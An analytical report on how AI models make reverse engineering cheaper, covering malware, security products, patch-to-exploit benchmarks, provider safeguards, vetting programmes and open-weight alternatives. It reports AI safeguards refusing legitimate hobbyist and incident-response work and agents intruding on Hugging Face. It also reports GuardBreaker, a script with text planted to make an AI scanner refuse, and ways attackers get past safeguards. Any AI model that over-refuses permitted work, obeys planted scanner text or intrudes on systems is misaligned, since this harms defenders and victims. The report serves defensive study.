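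BLA also did little to hide the malware from antivirus products. By the time SentinelLABS published its findings, 19 products flagged each of the two Kremlin files, and at least ten flagged 31 of 34 related files. SentinelLABS points out that BLA's traps can serve as detection signatures, which is how its researchers found the files. But a match is only a reason to look more closely, because 178 of the 210 files had fewer than five malicious verdicts, and some of those may belong to the honest developers for whom Zhang wrote the tool.

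## What do attackers gain from AI that can read protected software?

BLA's intended users are honest developers, who hide their code from people who want to copy it. For them, cheaper reading is a threat.

Attackers gain most from reading three kinds of software. Security products keep many of their detection rules on the user's computer. Patches reveal the flaws they repair. Commercial programs may contain trade secrets, licence checks or undiscovered flaws that the vendor hoped obfuscation would hide.

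### Security products

An endpoint product is security software that runs on each computer and watches for malware and intruders. It often has to block a program within moments, so some of its rules have to be stored on the computer. Vendors may encrypt or obfuscate these rules, but the product has to undo this protection before applying them. An attacker with a copy of the product can therefore recover the rules, given enough time and skill.

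*The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that work that once took skilled reverse engineers weeks now takes days with AI. Elze's employer, the American security consultancy TrustedSec, used language models to study five commercial endpoint products. The models mapped each product, summarised its parts and compared versions, while people checked the results and made the difficult judgements. The same approach worked on different vendors' products with only small changes. Elze thinks this is because the vendors face similar commercial pressures and have made similar design choices.

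TrustedSec, which sells security testing and advice, did not name the products or publish hours worked, so "weeks to days" is a practitioner's estimate, like Check Point's for XLoader. The founders of Airlock Digital describe an even larger saving, from months of manual work, in *How AI is putting pressure on EDR*, a sponsored interview with Wilson (2026). Airlock sells allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run and so depends less on secret detection rules. Both companies benefit if customers trust endpoint products less, but neither claim is surprising given the results on SRE-Bench.

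Malware authors already test their files against security products, but a product's rules also show why it blocks a file and what to change. The ransomware operator whom Sophos discovered tried more than 70 ways to evade security products, and could have skipped much of that trial and error by reading the products' rules.

This could undo some of the benefit that AI brings to malware analysis. In the invented example of the gang with 10,000 variants, a model cut the cost of one reading from $500 to $20. Defenders would lose all of that saving if the share of variants they had to read rose from 2 to 50 per cent. A rise that large seems unlikely, but even a small one would let more malware reach victims before anyone read it.

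Elze advises organisations to assume that attackers know what their endpoint product misses, and to rely more on other controls. These include blocking unapproved programs, watching for unusual sign-ins and network traffic, and planting decoy files and accounts that no honest user would touch. Decoys still depend on secrecy, but each organisation chooses its own, so an attacker can't identify them by taking apart a product that thousands of customers share.

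### Patches

An attacker who compares a program before and after a security update can work out what the update fixed, then attack computers that haven't installed it. This used to be slow, specialised work. WannaCry, the 2017 worm that disrupted parts of Britain's health service, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, timed how long Anthropic's models took to identify a flaw from its patch and prove it by crashing the unpatched software. The models had the source code for 18 Firefox fixes, but for 21 fixes to the core of Windows they had only the compiled code, some public notes and the function names that Microsoft publishes. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, ran a similar test on 100 flaws in 53 open-source projects, giving the models only compiled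 code. Both teams switched off the models' usual safeguards.

| Software | Model | Flaws confirmed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | First in 12 minutes, 13 within 40 minutes, all in about 3 hours |
| Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | First in 31 minutes, all within 6 hours |
| Open-source projects | GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 2.1 hours per task on average |
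| Open-source projects | Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 1.3 hours per task on average |
| Open-source projects | Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 5.8 hours per task on average |

The times for Firefox and Windows are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so they apply only if someone runs the attempts in parallel. The Windows times also exclude about two hours of automatic preparation. The averages in the last three rows are too high, because they include time the models spent trying to turn the flaw into a working attack. None of these differences changes the finding that a model now needs minutes or hours. The 18 Windows results cost about $2,200, or roughly $120 each.

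Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much a patch helps in finding the flaw it fixes. On 20 of their tasks, GPT-5.6 found the flaw 55 per cent of the time when given only the old program, and 90 per cent of the time, at lower cost, when given the patched one as well.

An earlier test produced weaker results. David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent 20 security updates for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. It located the repaired code in 10 and named the right kind of flaw in 11. But in seven of the 10 failures, the supporting software never passed the relevant code to the model, so better tools might have helped more than a better model. The agent did not invent flaws in five other updates that contained no security fix.

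An attacker who knows where a flaw is still has to build a working attack. GPT-5.6 produced one for only 20 of the 100 flaws, Claude Opus 5 for six and Kimi K3 for none. Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had successfully attacked, adding standard compiler protections, and the model succeeded against only two. Chance and technical faults explain some of that drop. A real attacker also has to find vulnerable computers, reach them and avoid detection. Even so, the analysis was often the step that required the scarcest skill.

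### The race to install the fix

Defenders are slower to distribute and install fixes. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test were public in the source code for a median of 19 days before users received them in a release, though Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of computers and forces a restart only on day 11. These are among the faster systems. The Hacker News (2026) cites Verizon's findings that the median time to fix a flaw attackers are already using rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, and that organisations fully fix only 26 per cent of such flaws.

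It also cites the Zero Day Clock, which puts the average time from disclosure to attack at less than 24 hours in 2026, down from about 53 days in 2024. That average covers attacks of every kind, so it can't show how much of the change is due to AI.

A simple calculation shows who loses most. Suppose an organisation updates its computers at a steady rate and takes T days to finish, and attackers need t days to prepare an attack. When they are ready,

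share of computers still unpatched = 1 − t/T

or zero if t is larger than T. In this invented example, AI cuts the attackers' preparation from 14 days to one:

| Time to update every computer | Unpatched after 14 days | Unpatched after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days | 0% | 90% |
| 60 days | 77% | 98% |

An organisation that takes ten days loses the most, because that used to be quick enough. One that takes 60 days was already badly exposed, and one that takes a day is still safe.

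Defenders can use the same analysis to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Claude Mythos Preview confirmed 13 of those 14. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings assume human attackers. A company that tested each patch with a model might choose a better order, but it would still have to install the patches.

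### Reverse Engineer Anything

In October 2026, a free project called Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) gave a much wider public access to analysis similar to that done by specialists at TrustedSec and Anthropic. REA connects AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex to established disassemblers and decompilers. A user can ask in plain language how a feature in an app works, and the agent inspects the program, explains its findings and shows the evidence.

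That month, InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reported that the project had over 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 24 November it had about 446,000. Stars are bookmarks, so the counts measure interest rather than use.

Many of the uses are harmless or valuable. The project's examples include recovering a sound calculation from DX-Ball, a 1996 computer game. The rebuilt function passed 3,205 tests and compiled to the same 63 bytes as the original. Another traces how the note-taking app Notion handles copied text, which could help a developer make another program work with Notion. The same kind of analysis could help an owner repair a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Take Software Apart. DevOps Teams Need a Plan*, sees an opportunity for companies to update old systems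 without the source code, but also risks to intellectual property and application security.

REA's developers say it is for lawful purposes such as research, education, interoperability and software preservation. But one of the requests they suggest is to study a feature in someone else's app and build a similar one, which some vendors use obfuscation to prevent. Whether that is legal depends on the case, and a disclaimer doesn't prevent unlawful use.

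REA probably adds more convenience than ability. Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026) describes a test on one simple app in which an agent with only screenshots did almost as well as one using REA. Skilled attackers also already knew how to use the underlying tools. REA most helps people who could not have set up those tools or interpreted the output themselves, including hobbyists and honest developers as well as criminals.

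Experts can do much more with their own systems. Zorz reports that Intezer, which rebuilt the Turla backdoor, also used AI to rebuild source code for Apple's Finder and the workplace chat program Slack, then added a new feature to Slack.

### Protection sold as a defence against AI

Companies that sell software protection have responded by presenting AI as a reason to buy it. PreEmptive's *AI Is Now Your Attacker's Best Friend* describes a family of models trained to turn compiled code back into source code. PreEmptive says these models did more than twice as well as GPT-4o and Ghidra, a widely used decompiler, at producing code that compiled and ran. This is a good argument that ordinary compiled code is easy to read, but it isn't evidence that PreEmptive's obfuscation would stop a current model.

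Thales offers more direct evidence for its own product, Sentinel Envelope Plus, in the experiment where protection raised Claude Opus 4.7's token use 970-fold. Bear says the company planted ten flaws in a small program and told the model that the program contained some. The model found eight in the unprotected version in just over three minutes, but none in the protected version in nearly seven hours. It had asked for and received extra tools for the protected version, including a debugger, and written some of its own.

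The difference is large, but it comes from one program, one model and apparently one run of each version. The protected run used 332 million tokens, which would cost about $3,300 at GPT-6 Astra's standard input price before any discounts. A gang that expected to earn millions from a flaw could afford many such attempts, perhaps with a stronger model. Nobody has published an independent test of the strongest models against products like Thales's.

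Thales stresses that the flaws remain in the program, but says protection gives vendors more time to find and fix them, according to FutureCISO's *Thales unveils software protection against AI-led reverse engineering* (2026). A vendor that relies on protection instead of fixing the flaws leaves its customers exposed to the next, more capable model. Protection also hinders independent researchers who would have reported the flaws.

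### The argument about secrecy

Security specialists have long warned against relying on keeping a system's design secret. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have preferred to assume that the enemy knows the whole design, and to keep secret only a key that the owner can easily change. By that standard, detection rules on a customer's computer and passwords inside a program were never safe. Quarkslab, which sells obfuscation, concedes that "obfuscation is not security" and calls it a way to multiply the attacker's costs.

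Secrecy can also harm honest researchers more than it harms criminals. Elze says some vendors of security products refuse to sell to researchers or insist on large minimum orders. Attackers can get copies anyway, for instance from customer trials or files uploaded to VirusTotal.

Secrecy can make an attack unprofitable even if the protection it gives is, as Elze calls it, "temporary friction". Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, points out that experts could always read compiled software, but their labour was usually too expensive for this to be practical. AI has lowered that cost, and most vendors have not yet built anything to replace the protection that the expense gave them.

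The loss of secrecy also benefits customers and independent researchers, who can inspect closed software without the vendor's permission. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 core Windows components for flaws, using only compiled code. The models found 146 previously unknown flaws for $53,500 in token costs, or about $370 each. All of them could crash Windows, though not all would help someone break in.

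Microsoft publishes the names of many Windows functions to help other developers. Without these names, GPT-6 Sol found 37 per cent fewer flaws. Withholding the names would therefore hide some flaws from criminals, but also from people who might report them.

Microsoft has the Windows source code and can search it more easily than any outsider. Whether this lets it find the flaws first depends partly on how many there are. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers gain while both sides have found only a few of the flaws, and lose once both have found most of them. Windows still seems to be in the early stage, because GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in the last third of its token budget, up from 22 in the middle third. In 77 of 110 cases where one AI model discovered an unknown flaw, another had already examined the same function without reporting it, so a vendor that searches with one model can't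 assume that an attacker with a different one will find nothing.

A vendor that finds a flaw first still has to fix it. Elze says an attacker can use a discovery within days, while a vendor needs weeks or quarters to confirm it, test a fix and release it in stages.

### How this changes the verdict on malware

Defenders do most of the reading of malware, so making it easier mainly helps them. Judging AI by malware alone would therefore make it look better for defenders than it is. Patches are probably the most important reason, because the measured times for turning a patch into an exploit are already far shorter than most organisations take to update. A criminal who gets in through an unpatched flaw may also need no obfuscated malware, in which case better malware analysis wouldn't offset the attacker's gain.

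How much faster patch analysis offsets the benefits of better malware detection depends on how quickly each defender can update. People whose phones and browsers update themselves may gain more from the detection than they lose to the patch analysis. A hospital may have medical devices that it can update only during planned maintenance, or only when the manufacturer allows it. AI could help its security team find out within hours what an intruder's malware did, but the intruder may have got in because AI had analysed a patch even faster, revealing a flaw that the hospital had not yet fixed.

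## Do restrictions on AI models help defenders or attackers?

A hospital's security team and the intruder it is investigating may be customers of the same AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI try to help defenders without helping attackers by restricting some kinds of security work to people they have vetted. This favours defenders only if the restrictions hinder attackers more than they hinder everyone else.

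### Why providers struggle to tell users apart

A malware analyst might upload a program and ask a model how it works and which servers it contacts. A hobbyist might ask the same about the software in a television, and an intruder about a hospital's remote-access program, possibly in identical words. To tell these requests apart, the provider would need to know who owns the program and what the user plans to do with the answer. Users can state a purpose, but an intruder can lie about it.

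Providers use automated classifiers to flag requests that are likely to be risky. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, notes that Anthropic's usage policy does not rule out security research on a system the user owns, but a classifier can assess only the requested task.

OpenAI lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing, so its categories overlap. It lists reverse engineering only under offensive testing, although malware analysts do it all the time.

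### What Anthropic and OpenAI restrict

Anthropic usually has an older model answer risky security requests. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 may switch to Opus 4.8 when someone asks for an exploit, a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) or a search for flaws in a binary. Users can still search source code for flaws, so a vendor can check its own program freely, but an outside researcher with only the compiled version may not be able to.

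Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the restrictions on the more capable Fable models "intentionally broad" and says people doing security work should expect frequent model switches. The classifiers also check the files a model reads, so a malware sample can trigger a switch even if the analyst's question is harmless.

Switching users from a newer model to Opus 4.8 is a fairly mild restriction. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse, but an attacker who does get its help still has a capable assistant. It did about as well as the best human analysts in Doria and colleagues' study.

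Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and now calls it Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers malware analysis. The higher tiers are for organisations that carry out authorised attacks.

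| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Can individuals apply? | Yes | Yes |
| What individuals must provide | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Proof of identity and a physical security key |
| Fewer refusals from the strongest models? | Yes, including Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | None given |

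An independent malware analyst can apply to have Anthropic's strongest models refuse fewer requests, but cannot do the same with OpenAI's. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is working on relaxing them for Blue users too.

Neither programme automatically covers work for clients, though many attack victims hire an outside firm to investigate. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service and takes about a week to review each one. OpenAI does not allow firms to include Daybreak in a service for customers and directs them to a partner programme. A firm that has not applied before a client's emergency may have to work without the extra access.

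Some defenders may not qualify for access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access. A company that analyses malware for the police may therefore find it harder to get approval than one that works for banks.

OpenAI can also temporarily suspend a user for suspicious activity with its most cyber-capable models, according to its page *Cybersecurity checks*. If a company has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole company. On the same page, OpenAI acknowledges that its system may sometimes flag legitimate defensive work.

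### The dispute over lawful reverse engineering

Complaints about these safeguards began well before Reverse Engineer Anything became popular. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, IBM's Valentina Palmiotti said the model refused even to read a blog post loosely related to security, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95 per cent of early sessions ran without switching to another model, but most of those users were probably not doing security work.

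The complaints spread to hobbyists in autumn. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to 12 October. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, describes a user who lost an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse" after reverse engineering Samsung televisions. Others received warnings after working on hardware or their own code. Claude users reported refusals rather than bans. Some were trying to revive devices their manufacturers had abandoned, or to remove advertising that tracked them. According to Cornelißen, one was analysing a network driver for a 3D printer he owned.

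On 26 October an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. Cornelißen found no official statement from OpenAI, and no reply from Anthropic specifically about reverse engineering.

Koebler thinks big AI companies are using the blocks to protect other big companies from their customers. Gogineni's explanation is simpler and fits what is known about classifiers, but it may not cover every case. *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, in Tom's Hardware, reports users' claims that Claude now has an instruction not to recreate existing games. Scammers had been threatening developers with clones of their unfinished games, so such a rule could protect small studios too.

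Nobody has published a count of wrongly blocked users, and outsiders can't check most individual reports. Anthropic's billing rules hint that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where its classifiers raise the fewest false alarms, and these don't include cybersecurity.

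Enforcement errors do more damage when users can't find out what triggered them. In August 2026 a developer posted *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* on OpenAI's forum, asking the company to identify the request and the rule behind each automated warning. These details would help honest developers avoid a second warning, but they would also help attackers learn where the limits are.

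### What restrictions can achieve

The best argument for restrictions is that they give defenders a head start. If only vetted defenders can use a new model's full abilities for a few months, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as capable. A four-month head start is much longer than organisations typically take to fix a flaw attackers are already using, but organisations fully fix only a minority of such flaws.

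Verification also makes misuse riskier, because a vetted user has shown identification and the provider can review stored conversations and withdraw access. This should deter a bank's employee more than a criminal with a stolen passport or a bought account. In November the NCSC found attackers using illicitly resold access to models, so some were evading controls on who could have an account.

Novices probably lose the most when a provider refuses to help, because they can't do the work themselves. In Basque and colleagues' study, novices gained more from a model than experts did. But junior analysts at small companies are in the same position as novice criminals. Large security companies can apply for access, appeal against mistakes and keep a second model ready, while a school's only technician may not have time for any of this.

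Safeguards can work unevenly. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's refusals left it with no gradable result for any game or firmware, but it did very well on the simulated malware. This is useful to malware analysts, but the refusals would also have stopped someone trying to repair a device.

### Can attackers use open-weight models instead?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to the strongest closed models. Whether he is right depends on how far open-weight models lag behind those closed models.

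In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so attackers who switch to GLM-5.2 may save money.

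The gap on large, protected programs looks much wider. GLM-5.2 did not fully solve any SRE-Bench task. Its best category was firmware, where Vals AI gives it 0.83 points out of 6, compared with 3.17 for GPT-5.5. This does not contradict AISI's estimate, because GPT-5.5 came out only two months before GLM-5.2, and SRE-Bench has no published score for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a company that has released the weights of other models, scored only slightly below GPT-5.5 overall.

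A few months can also make a big difference. GPT-5.5 was among the leading models in April but fully solved very few SRE-Bench programs, and by autumn GPT-6 Astra could fully solve most of them. If open-weight models take another six months to reach that level, defenders with access to Astra will have a real advantage until then. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that closed models have made since April.

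Open-weight models come closer to closed models on some work that attackers care about. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 confirmed nearly three quarters as many flaws as GPT-5.6, although it built no working exploits. McIntosh (2026), in *To the Frontier and Back Again*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a previously unknown flaw in a Windows service in 76 minutes, including about an hour of setup. When he repeated the search with open-weight models, GLM found a flaw unaided and most of the others found one with some help. This was easier than starting from nothing, because McIntosh already knew there was something to find. The open-weight models also took "a lot less convincing" to do the work.

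Defenders can switch to open-weight models too, so what matters is how much each side loses after switching. Let b be the share of users that safeguards block, w the share of blocked users who switch to an open-weight model, and q how much of the work that model can do compared with the restricted one. Then

share of work lost = b × (1 − w × q)

The figures below are invented. At first the open-weight model can do 70 per cent of the work. Later it catches up, and every blocked attacker switches to it.

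| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90% | 20% |
| Blocked users who switch at first | Two thirds | One quarter |
| Work lost at first | 48% | 16.5% |
| Blocked users who switch later | All | One quarter |
| Work lost later | 0% | 15% |

The restriction favours defenders at first and attackers later, even though the safeguards have not changed. In this example, defenders switch to open-weight models less often because some lack suitable hardware or need their employer's permission. A provider could respond by relaxing its safeguards as open-weight models catch up, or by blocking fewer defenders from the start.

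### When a refusal helps the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a large volume of the intruders' commands and attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran the model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

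The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, whose activity SentinelLABS later traced. Restrictions on customers therefore did not prevent this attack, but they hindered the response. Hugging Face had the expertise and hardware to switch models quickly, but many other victims would not.

Attackers can also try to provoke refusals. ESET found an example, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained text meant to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code, which installed a program for delivering further malware. The text had no effect on what the script did when it ran. ESET does not report that the text fooled a real scanner, so the example shows that attackers are trying this technique but not how well it works.

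The damage from a refusal depends on how the defender's system handles it. If the system treats a refusal as a clean result, the malware gets through. ESET advises companies to investigate further whenever a model gives no answer, and never to let one model alone decide that code is safe. A refusal then serves as a warning sign, since most harmless scripts would not trigger one. Following up still takes time, because another model or a person has to examine the file.

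Cisco Talos argues that defenders have an advantage because an intruder has to avoid notice at every step. But if a model refuses partway through an investigation, the lost time may let the intruder finish before a person takes over. Talos also tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, and found that making a model reason for longer sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

Talos wants each organisation to set its own limits and to be able to lift some of them in an emergency. Organisations can already do this with an open-weight model. The provider of a commercial model would still have to vet customers in advance to check that they were not attackers. Cisco also sells security products, and would benefit from more control over the models inside them.

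### Three ways to limit misuse

Vetted access depends on who the user is. Providers could instead limit what a tool does, or let a model explain malicious code but not write it.

A tool limited to analysis might accept a suspicious file and return a fixed report, without letting the user give the model other instructions. Anthropic already accepts applications for defensive products of this kind, in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A small company could use such a tool without going through vetting itself. But analysis alone would help an attacker who wants to understand a patch or a security product, so the tool would also have to reject ordinary software. Malware authors could test their obfuscation on it too, but they would risk the operator keeping copies and using them to write detection rules.

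A model that is restricted to explaining malicious code, not writing it, would suit someone who needs to know what a script does, but deeper analysis often involves writing code. Check Point's researchers needed scripts to decrypt XLoader, and Intezer's agents rebuilt an entire backdoor. This restriction would also do little against attackers who ask for harmless-looking parts one at a time, or who only want to find the flaw that a patch fixed.

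| Approach | Who or what it stops | Main weakness | Evidence that it favours defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | People who can't or won't prove who they are | Excludes some honest analysts, and criminals may buy or steal access | Vetted defenders finish investigations sooner, few honest applicants fail, and blocked attackers do worse with other models |
| Analysis-only tools | Requests to write or run attacks | Attackers can also use analysis | Small organisations stop more malware, and few authors use the tool to improve theirs |
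| Explaining but not writing malicious code | Direct requests for malware | Blocks some analysis tools and misses harmless-looking parts | Analysts work as well as with an unrestricted model, while test attackers take much longer |

Researchers could test the third approach fairly easily by giving one group of security professionals an unrestricted model and another group a model that only explains malicious code. Both groups would analyse a malware sample and build a harmless stand-in for one. The restriction would favour defenders if it slowed the building much more than the analysis.

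Vetted access is harder to study because the people who apply differ from those who don't. If OpenAI extends Astra's relaxed safeguards to Daybreak Blue, however, it could compare how long the same analysts take to investigate similar samples before and after the change. It would also need to check whether misuse by Blue accounts rose. Researchers could examine records recovered from attackers' computers, as Talos has done, to see whether people whom a provider had refused gave up, switched to an open-weight model or bought somebody else's account.
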